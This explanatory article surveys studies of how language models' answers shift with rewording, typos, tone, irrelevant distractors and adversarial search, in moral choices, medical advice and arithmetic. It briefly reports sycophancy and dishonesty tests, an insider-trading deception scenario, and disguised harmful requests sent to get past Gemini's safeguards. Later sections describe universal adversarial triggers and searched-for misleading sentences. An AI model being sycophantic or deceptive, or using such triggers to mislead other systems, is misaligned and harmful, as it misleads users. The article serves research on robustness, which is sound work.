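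Henselmans and Prinzhorn ran the original scenario in six batches of 300, and the rate varied far less between those batches than between the altered versions. This comparison supports their claim that surface changes affected the four unstable models.

A smaller project from 2026 had much noisier data. Participants in an AI safety training course spent five days testing 14 models for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They made 26 variations of their prompts, from typing errors to changes of sentiment, and ran each variation four times and each original 20 times. The effects were inconsistent across models and tests. More capable models were not clearly more consistent, and changes of sentiment did not clearly have larger effects than typing errors.

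In the sycophancy test, changing the prompt moved nearly every model's score more than repeating the original did. The evidence was less clear in the other two tests. Presenting a question as hypothetical also made models consistently more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones, though this arguably changes the question itself. The project found no trend with capability, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because there were only seven original prompts and many scores were close to the minimum or maximum.

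### Choices that survived rewording

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on many more situations. In each of its 285 questions, the model chooses between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object that is about to be damaged. In one, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor, and the model must say which it would move under cover first. Four human raters chose the object every time, but nine models chose the person or animal in 7 to 79 per cent of their responses.

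The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase every question to test whether the wording mattered. Two other models checked that the meaning, constraints and order of the options were unchanged, which left 262 paraphrases. Four models answered each one four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points, with 95% interval |
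|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of the changes is statistically reliable. For DeepSeek and Kimi, the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect, but Jev's interval is so wide that a fall of 20 points remains possible.

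This doesn't contradict the insider-trading result, because Henselmans and Prinzhorn compared the most extreme of many versions of one situation, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over 262 situations with one paraphrase each. As with test scores, a steady average can hide individual changes. Even when the prompt stayed identical, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi each gave both answers within four attempts on more than a third of the 285 questions.

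Changes of content had much clearer effects. In a separate test, the researchers stopped four models partway through their written reasoning and added a sentence stating that living beings take priority over property. The models then chose the person or animal 19 to 38 points more often than after a neutral sentence. When three Qwen models had written such a sentence themselves, removing it made them choose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often, while paraphrasing it had no comparable effect.

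### Typos, spaces and tone in patients' messages

Patients increasingly ask chatbots about their symptoms, and their writing styles vary. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 messages, some from Reddit users and some from GPT-4 writing as cancer patients. They gave them to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. From each reply they extracted three recommendations: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician, and whether to get a test, referral or other medical resource.

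The researchers also reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred even then. The table gives the extra changes in advice, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
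| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Typing errors, extra spaces and a switch to lower case carry no clinical information, but they changed the home-care advice in about 6 or 7 more cases out of 100 than rerunning the unchanged input did. The other two recommendations changed less often.

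The result for extra spaces needs some caution because the published example also contains the stray word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman. The example meant to remove her gender lists her as male. If the test data had these faults too, the inserted words may have caused some of the changes. The examples of typing errors and lower case don't have this problem.

Overall accuracy did not change on these messages, but the models more often switched to home care for patients who, according to clinicians, needed more care. The increase was 1.8 points for typing errors, 3.1 for extra spaces and 5.9 for colorful language. Since overall accuracy stayed the same, errors in the other direction must have become rarer. Being wrongly told to stay at home is usually the more dangerous mistake for a patient, and an average score does not show that it became more common.

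Tone is a harder case because it might be medically relevant. The uncertain version of a message about a rash begins "I think I've developed a rash" and ends "I'm not sure". A doctor could reasonably treat that as a less reliable report. The colorful version begins "Oh god", which suggests distress, and distress can accompany worse symptoms. Exclamation marks may also suggest distress. A model that changes its advice in response to tone isn't necessarily making a mistake, so we need to know how doctors respond to the same messages.

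### The same edits, read by doctors

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with ten physicians and five models that are now well behind the best. The physicians and models answered yes or no to the same three questions about home care, visits and resources. No physician saw two versions of one case. The study counted the majority verdict of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer. The changes of tone were milder than before. In a post about arms that sometimes hurt after a sneeze, the colorful version only added the word "really".

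On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the correct answer 91.7 per cent of the time and individual physicians 90.5 per cent. With colorful language, GPT-4o's score was 10.1 points lower, and the physicians' score was 6.9 points lower by the same calculation. Some of both falls may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers changed the tone only of patients' own messages but compared the results with a baseline that included exam questions.

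The physicians and some models differed more clearly when the researchers changed the patient's gender. The researchers had excluded cases that mentioned sex-specific conditions. The physicians' accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points on any of the three questions, while GPT-4o lost an average of 3.4 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 10.4 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 15.0.

A stricter analysis included only the cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over all the changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.3 lost 3.5, Qwen2.5 lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2. The physicians gained 0.8, but they were bound to look steady because the cases were selected for the consistency of their verdicts. The losses still show that models changed their advice for the worse where most doctors saw no reason to. A steady model isn't necessarily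 a good adviser, since MedGemma lost only 1.3 points but was the least accurate model on the original cases.

The two studies found errors in different directions. In *The Medium is the Message*, the edits tended to reduce the care that models recommended. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and edits often made this worse. The studies used different models and question formats, which may explain the contrast. Either way, users can't correct for the problem by assuming that a chatbot's advice is always too cautious or too relaxed.

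Some conclusions about medical wording go further than the data. Alkaeed (2026) warns in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful outputs. But the tests used 100 exam questions and older models, and GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell only from 99 to 94 per cent when the sentence structure changed. The tests also wrongly treated "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body.

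### When patients tell the story themselves

Real patients tell their story in their own way, which differs from a doctor's summary by more than typing errors. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in the voices of two patients, one who dwelt on money and work and one who dwelt on family and tradition. Twelve fairly small open models chose the right answer in 63.5 per cent of cases with the clinical version, 54.6 per cent with the first patient's version and 53.1 per cent with the second.

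In one case, the clinical version says that a man with dementia has no hallucinations, while in the patient's account he says that he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of the 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease from the clinical version, but eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations, when given the patient's account. The models apparently treated the mention of phantoms as a report of hallucinations, even though the man denied seeing any.

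These retellings are far from trivial changes, since they were more than twice as long as the clinical versions and most added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Three physicians confirmed that a sample of 300 retellings had kept the original facts, but nobody asked physicians to diagnose from them, so we don't know how much accuracy doctors would have lost. Missing facts can't fully explain the models' lower accuracy, because in 84 cases the retelling happened to include the complete original text, and the models still did 6.8 points worse than with the clinical version.

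Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14 per cent of the gap. Having the same model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary, then answer from the summary alone, cut the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 among the 11 models that could do this. However, the models sometimes invented plausible details in their summaries.

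## Why does irrelevant text lead models to wrong answers?

In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88, or 190 kiwis. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average" doesn't change the answer, because small kiwis still count. But when Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, gave that version to OpenAI's o1-mini and to Llama 3 8B, both answered 185.

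Both solutions are correct through the doubling of 44 to 88, but the models then subtract the five small kiwis and use 83 in the final sum. They turned the clause about size, a distractor, into a step of the calculation. School arithmetic is useful for studying distractors because each problem has one right answer and the written steps often show where a solution went wrong.

### One unrelated sentence

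An earlier experiment used distractors that were mostly easier to recognize. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. For example, a problem about tickets for fairground rides might also give somebody's shoe size. They used templates to make 58,052 such problems, a collection they called GSM-IC, and tested models on 4,000 of them.

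OpenAI's Codex, prompted to write out its steps, solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72 per cent of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved just 6 of the 100 problems in every version. That is a harsh standard, since each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each version would get all 40 right only 13 per cent of the time. The fall from 95 to 72 per cent probably exaggerates the effect too. The researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, so some of the original successes may have been lucky, and almost any change to the text could have turned them into failures.

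But luck can't explain why some irrelevant sentences did more harm than others. Codex scored 63 per cent when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, compared with 81 per cent when it was off topic. It also did worse when the sentence involved a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem (68 per cent) rather than a stranger (77 per cent). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less.

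The solutions went wrong in different ways. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts her two months, so a year's soap costs $48. The distractor adds that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. One solution treated the ten months as the time between Maria's purchases and arrived at $960. Another never used the number ten, but left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and arrived at $96. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found both kinds of error, in the choice of steps and in the arithmetic, using artificial problems where they could control the distractors precisely.

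Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72 to 78 per cent, and taking a majority vote among 20 solutions raised it to 88. At least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7 per cent of the problems. Twenty attempts give the model many chances to be right, but the result suggests that it could still solve the problems and that the irrelevant information made wrong solutions more likely.

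### Was the clause really irrelevant?

The kiwi problem belongs to GSM-NoOp, a harder collection in which every distractor looks relevant. "NoOp" is short for "no operation", because the added clause should not change the calculation. Accuracy fell from 94.9 to 63.1 per cent for GPT-4o, from 92.7 to 77.4 for o1-preview, and from 80.7 to 18.0 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the added clause, generally didn't restore its accuracy, although it helped some weaker models considerably.

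Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning formally. On this view, a model subtracts when it reads an irrelevant remark about part of a quantity because similar remarks called for subtraction in many of its training problems. They also noticed that models tended to multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

Statisticians have criticized *GSM-Symbolic* mainly for a different experiment, which changed only the names and numbers in problems. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated that experiment on 20 open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new problems also had larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences they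 reported in *GSM-Symbolic* are not significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts).

None of this explains away the kiwi result. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, far more than the standard error of about 5 points that comes from the choice of the 100 underlying problems.

A more serious objection is that some of the clauses may not be irrelevant. GSM-NoOp was never released, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) rebuilt it with 945 usable distractors written by Claude Opus 4.6. These caused drops in accuracy close to those in the original paper, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the distractors irrelevant. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0 to 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

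Some of the clauses were clearly right to reject, such as one saying that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which changes the total. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* argues that models make a reasonable guess when they use such details, because people don't usually mention things that don't matter. It also presents the result as a sign that newer models have overcome the problem. But the same version of GPT-4o that had lost 32 points in the original experiment did equally well on the filtered set, so the improvement must come mainly from the choice of problems.

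The filter may also have removed too much. It rejected a clause saying that last season's bags had held 8 kilograms each, although the problem was about the present bags and most readers would ignore the clause. If GPT-5.5 tends to call a clause ambiguous whenever language models find it confusing, the remaining clauses will be the easy ones. A second model, Claude Opus, would have kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, and the drops on that larger set were also too small to distinguish from zero. This strengthens the objection, but no human readers checked either set.

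Some of the original errors are hard to defend as reasonable guesses. One problem asks what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and adds that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The right answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, did use a human check. They added distractors to school mathematics problems in Bangla, and a native speaker with mathematical training confirmed that each problem's answer had not changed. The distractors included quantities belonging to other people, irrelevant properties such as weight, and events that were cancelled or reversed. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 77 to 54 per cent on one set of problems and from 72 to 49 per cent on another. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain such large losses on checked problems. However, the problems contained 2.7 distractors on average,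 and none of the seven models in the main comparison had more than 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the comparison is weak evidence about the largest models.

### Thousands of words of noise

People often give models much more irrelevant text than a single clause. A search tool may return useless documents, or a user may change the subject in a long conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested this with NoisyBench, which combines 11 existing sets of questions and tasks:

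- three on answering from documents;
- three on logic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science;
- three on a model's claims about itself, its desire to survive and its social biases;
- two on using software tools to serve customers of an airline and a shop.

Each of the 2,766 questions appeared in four conditions: alone, after 100 random documents, after 20 random chats between other users and a chatbot, and after text that resembled the question but was supposed to be useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the lookalike text, but the document tests already included their own misleading passages. The added text was usually more than 12,000 tokens long, or roughly 9,000 English words.

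The table shows the average scores, with the proportional loss in brackets. All of these models are now well behind the best.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Question-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 (−9.0%) | 62.5 (−19.6%) | 48.0 (−38.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 (−7.6%) | 56.9 (−19.3%) | 45.6 (−35.4%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 (−25.3%) | 59.4 (−17.9%) | 47.6 (−34.2%) |
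| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 (−15.1%) | 54.9 (−23.8%) | 50.2 (−30.3%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 (−15.2%) | 49.3 (−16.1%) | 35.0 (−40.5%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 45.2 (−22.6%) | 46.5 (−20.4%) | 32.7 (−43.9%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 (−64.2%) | 23.0 (−29.2%) | 6.3 (−80.6%) |

These averages exaggerate the typical loss because they are harmonic means. A harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. If one of two scores of 80 drops to 10, the ordinary average falls from 80 to 45, but the harmonic mean falls from 80 to about 18.

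With ordinary averages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses are 7.5, 16.1 and 28.9 per cent. The largest loss in the table, 80.6 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama 8B, shrinks to 45 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the shop test, where that model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

Length may also contribute to the losses, since the clean prompts were far shorter. But content matters too, because when the researchers held total length constant, mixing several kinds of distractor caused larger losses than using any one kind alone.

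### What a person would ignore

A person would see at once that the random documents and chats had nothing to do with the question, but the question-like text can be directly relevant. For example, the text before a question about who has won the most Grammy awards for album of the year includes fans' comments that Taylor Swift has the most, with four, and a passage that credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five.

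In another case, the question is which of two parents who refused to sign a permission slip strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. But the added text apparently told stories about the same two people, and the model's reasoning cited one in which the woman accepted her husband's view. A careful person might have used that story too. The 38.3 per cent figure therefore includes both failures to ignore useless text and failures to judge misleading evidence, so only the random conditions are a fair test of irrelevant text.

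Lee and colleagues blur this distinction in their most alarming claim, that random text alone can make a model misaligned. Their evidence comes from the bias test, where a model is asked, for example, whether a lawyer or a bartender did well in high school when the text doesn't give the answer. They say random distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5, but their own table lists 60.5 as the score with question-like text. The score was 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 93.0 to 33.7 has the same problem, since it scored 87.0 and 85.0 in the random conditions.

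The random chats did lower Gemini's scores sharply elsewhere, from 84.4 to 53.7 on the survival test and from 74.8 to 40.0 on the shop test. But random text didn't always make models less safe. When researchers sent Gemini harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, it refused 38 per cent of them on clean prompts and 49 per cent after random documents. The refusal rate for gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, fell from 82 to 76 per cent.

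### From extra text to a wrong step

One reason models use unrelated text is that surrounding text is often useful even when it doesn't contain the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B continue the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's top choices for the next word included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's primary language came first, the top choices became words such as "Spanish". But irrelevant sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the correct word in every model tested except one. A model that ignored everything outside the question would avoid this drop, but it would also miss helpful context such as the sentence about Russia.

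The usual explanation for larger errors is that the model gives too much weight to the distractor, writes down a false premise and then builds on it. The kiwi solutions fit this well. Once the model writes that the small kiwis must be subtracted from the total, its answer will be wrong even though the remaining arithmetic is correct.

Lee and colleagues looked for where this process begins in a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They gave Qwen3 4B simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added, such as a 46 per cent probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. Attention to these details was much stronger when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

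This is only a correlation. Attention to the cat's weight may cause the error, but if something else has already led the model to use the weight, it will also attend to it while writing the calculation. Hard problems might produce both strong attention to the distractor and wrong answers. A better test would be to weaken that attention and see whether the answer improves.

The evidence on similarity has a related weakness. Accuracy fell and the written reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. But the researchers pooled random and question-like text in this comparison, so the most similar distractors were probably also the ones written to mislead. The effect of topic in GSM-IC is better evidence, because Shi and colleagues varied the distractor sentences systematically while keeping the problems the same.

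Lee and colleagues also added up to ten question-like distractors per question and measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors. Since the researchers controlled that number, we can be fairly confident that the distractors caused the uncertainty, but this doesn't show that the uncertainty caused the wrong answers.

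The evidence that the written steps matter is somewhat better. In the experiment on moral choices described earlier, Li and colleagues changed models' decisions by adding or deleting one sentence of their reasoning. *†DAGGER* tests this with arithmetic. It makes a model list every quantity in a problem, mark which ones are distractors and show how the rest combine. An ordinary program then does the calculation. With this format and no extra training, Gemma 3 12B's losses from distractors fell from about 23 points to 13, but its score on one set of problems without distractors also fell, from 77 to 60 per cent. After training on the format, it did better than with ordinary written steps on both sets of problems, with and without distractors, although distractors still lowered its scores by 12 to 14 points.

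Some errors don't start with a false premise taken from the distractor. In one case from the bias test, a model read random documents before the question about the lawyer and the bartender. Its reasoning never referred to the documents. It assumed that the answer must be one of the two people, then followed the stereotype. Without the documents, a model had correctly answered that it couldn't tell. This is only one pair of answers, so chance, rather than the documents, may explain the error.

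### Longer reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues reported in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that longer reasoning made some models more easily distracted by irrelevant details, though it might be expected to help models notice that a detail is irrelevant. Lee and colleagues followed up by generating five answers to each question and sorting them by length. On clean prompts, longer answers were more accurate in some tests and less accurate in others. When the prompts contained question-like distractors, longer answers were less accurate for every model and test examined.

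Sorting answers by length can't show that length caused the errors. A model may write more because it is already having trouble with the problem, so stopping it early wouldn't necessarily give a better answer.

Models trained to reason at length were more robust to distractors in the Bangla experiment. Qwen3 8B lost 14 to 18 points, while most standard models lost between 18 and 41. But the reasoning models wrote about five times as much as the standard ones, and distractors made their output even longer. On one set, Qwen3 8B's average output rose from about 2,070 tokens to 3,660. So training a model to reason can help it resist distractors, even if its longest answers are the least reliable.

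### Tools and training

Lee and colleagues also turned their models into agents, which work through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search program or calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean prompts but worse in all three noisy conditions. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on the text around them, carry early mistakes into later steps and run searches based on irrelevant material, which bring in more of it. These explanations are plausible, but the published comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

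Prompting models to find the relevant material first made little consistent difference, and training them on example answers usually made the problem worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, worked better. The researchers then added a second reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information before answering.

For Qwen3 4B with question-like text, the average rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with the ordinary reward and to 33.4 with both rewards, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper reports a much larger gain with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the 11 scores in its table have a harmonic mean of only 44.6. Qwen3 30B improved by just one to three points. Reasoning that relied on distractors became less common during training, which supports the idea that such reasoning causes errors. But training also improved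 scores on clean prompts, so some of the gain may be unrelated to distractors.

Solved examples in the prompt can raise or lower a model's accuracy. In GSM-IC, showing Codex one solved problem with an irrelevant sentence raised its score on problems containing irrelevant text from 72 to 77 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, added irrelevant details to solved examples, such as the weight of marbles in a problem about counting them, and then tested models on questions without such details. The solutions in the examples remained correct, but the added details could lower accuracy substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks.

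### Where larger models hold steady

Neither random documents nor random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than 3 points on any of the three tests that required answering from documents. Its average losses came mostly from other tests, such as graduate-level science, where its score fell from 84.4 to 72.0 with either kind of random text. Irrelevant text may do less harm when a task already requires models to separate useful text from useless text, though NoisyBench wasn't designed to test that.

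Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, distractors generally hurt the larger ones less, but the two largest, at 14 and 32 billion, performed almost identically. The most encouraging result for recent models is still that Claude Opus 4.6 lost no more than 2 points on the filtered arithmetic problems, though this covers only short distractors in school mathematics. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children and even adults less accurate.

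## What do strings found by adversarial search show?

In an adversarial search, a person or program tries many additions to a prompt and keeps the ones that make the model fail. The distractors in those experiments weren't selected this way. Suppose that one addition in 10,000 makes a model get a certain question wrong. A user who adds something by chance will almost never run into the problem. But someone who tries 10,000 random additions has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and after 30,000 tries the chance is 95 per cent. A search guided by its failed attempts can be much quicker.

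A successful search proves that a damaging input exists and gives some idea of how hard it is to find, but not of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

### One word that works on almost every sentence

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for universal triggers, fixed pieces of text that push a model towards the same mistake on almost any input. One target was a language-inference test, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is outdoors" follows from "A man is playing a guitar in the park".

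Three models judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first. When it did, they recognized this in an average of 89.94 per cent of cases. Adding a single word, the same one every time, to the start of the second sentence reduced the average to 0.55 per cent. The researchers had used only two of the models to search for the word, but the third did just as badly.

Five words had nearly the same effect, and two of them were negations. One of the others was a noun for a sporting contest, which nobody would read as a denial, and its results match the figure of 0.55. The negations may not be neutral, because a reader might take one at the front of a sentence as a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a defensible answer.

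The models had learned to treat such words as a sign of contradiction, because in the training data the words appeared mostly in sentences that contradicted their partners. Wallace and colleagues could lower accuracy almost as much without searching the model. They counted which words went with contradictions in the data, put three of those words in front of the sentences, and cut one model's accuracy to between 1.5 and 3.8 per cent. The search was fairly weak where the models didn't rely on such a shortcut. For sentence pairs that really were contradictory, the best words it found lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

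They also attacked a model that judged whether film reviews were favorable, and barred the search from using words that express an opinion. Adding three words, one of them an actor's surname, cut the model's accuracy on favorable reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent.

All of these models were small networks trained for one task, so they are closer to older, narrow automation than to a modern chatbot.

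### Three sentences added to mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tried something similar on general models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To save money, they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without long reasoning, using 1,618 mathematics problems that it had solved. GPT-4o suggested up to 20 additions to each problem, and for 574 of the problems (35 per cent), one of these additions led V3 to a wrong answer. The stronger DeepSeek R1 got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong.

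These figures overstate the effect of the added text. A model that makes a random error in only 2 per cent of its attempts would fail at least once in 20 attempts on about a third of all problems, even with no added text. People who checked R1's failures by hand also judged that only 60 per cent of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80 per cent of those. That leaves roughly 55 real failures from the original 1,618 problems.

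The researchers then chose three sentences that didn't depend on the subject of the problem and added each one to 225 problems. The table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the rate without it, assuming that the paper gives its results in the same order as its examples.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20 per cent of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
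| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question asking if the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| An error with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The claim that the sentences triple R1's errors comes from the last row. R1 got 1.5 per cent of the unaltered problems wrong, and 4.5 per cent if a problem counts as wrong when R1 fails it with any of the three sentences. But that way of counting gives R1 three chances to fail instead of one. If its errors were random, three attempts at the *unaltered* problem would produce at least one error 4.4 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on the same hard problems, so the sentences may still have had some effect. Any effect was small in absolute terms, since doubling R1's error rate means three or four more wrong answers in 225.

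The paper's abstract states that the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with multiples of 1.0 and 1.24. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a later version of the study used 1,000 school mathematics problems and found that errors became up to 700 per cent more likely in some models. A model that rarely fails to begin with can still make few errors after such an increase.

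### Are the three sentences neutral?

The advice about saving can change the meaning of a problem. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes ten months to earn the money back. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500, or $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625. That would be right if Kim had to save 20 per cent of her profit, since she would then need a profit of $3,125 to have $2,500 left. The model apparently took the advice as a condition of the problem, much as other models subtracted the small kiwis. But R1 also failed on a problem about the function 2x² − ln x with the same advice added, where it is plainly irrelevant.

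The question about 175 is a false hint. On a geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 misapplied a theorem, ran into contradictions, and then answered 175 because "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". A stuck student might do the same if the hint seemed to come from the examiner. This is a weakness, but it is closer to excessive trust than to sensitivity to trivial changes.

Only the remark about cats is neutral in nearly any problem, and it seems to have done the least harm.

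Later work has found more powerful additions, but they are even less neutral. *Seirênes* (2026) trained a model to write hints to mislead a small Qwen model, and the hints also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A typical hint starts with a correct step and then adds a false one, such as concluding from two equal angles that a whole figure is symmetrical. A model that follows such a hint has failed to spot a bad argument that many people would also miss.

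The three sentences also made some answers longer. OpenAI's o1 wrote more than 1.5 times as much as before on 26 per cent of the altered problems, and R1 did so on 28 per cent. Length also varies when the prompt stays the same, so the sentences may not have caused all of these increases.

### How near is the nearest error?

A model can fail very rarely by chance and still have an error close to almost every input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can happen in image classifiers.

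A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for each color of each pixel. We can treat a picture with n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each number. Assume that the model labels the clean picture correctly and that its errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from the clean picture to that boundary.

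1. Noise can cause an error only by pushing the picture across the boundary, so the only part that matters is the part pointing straight at it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are.
2. The error rate μ is the probability that this number is larger than d. In symbols, μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.
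3. Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If noise of scale 0.1 causes errors 1 per cent of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the nearest error is 0.23 away.
4. The noise as a whole is much longer than that. Its squared length is the sum of n squares that average σ² each, so its length is about σ√n. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and 0.1 × √150,528 is about 39.

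The nearest error is therefore more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy picture. Random noise spreads its length over 150,528 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. A search can put the whole change in that direction. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, moves each number by 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the noise moves it by about 0.1.

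The same model appears to degrade gracefully when we test it with random noise. In this table, the boundary stays fixed while the noise increases.

| Scale of noise | Typical length of noise | Error rate | Distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.0002% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 39 | 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 78 | 12% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 155 | 28% | 0.23 |

Errors rise smoothly with the noise, as they should in a system that degrades gracefully, but there is always an error at a distance of 0.23.

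Making the model better at handling noise doesn't move the nearest error very far. If engineers cut the error rate at scale 0.1 from one in a hundred to one in a billion, the nearest error moves from 0.23 to 0.60, which is still tiny next to 39.

This calculation assumes that the errors fill a half-space. If they instead lay outside a large sphere centered on the clean picture, noise could cause errors 1 per cent of the time even though the nearest one was about 39 away. Ford and colleagues therefore tested real networks, finding the level of noise that caused errors 1 per cent of the time for each picture and then searching for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to what the formula predicts. In one case, noise of scale 0.08 made a network label a picture as a miniature poodle 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away,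 and the search found one at 0.189. It also found an error of a different kind at only 0.024. One network trained to recognize handwritten digits was an exception, because training had made it more resistant to small deliberate changes but not to noise.

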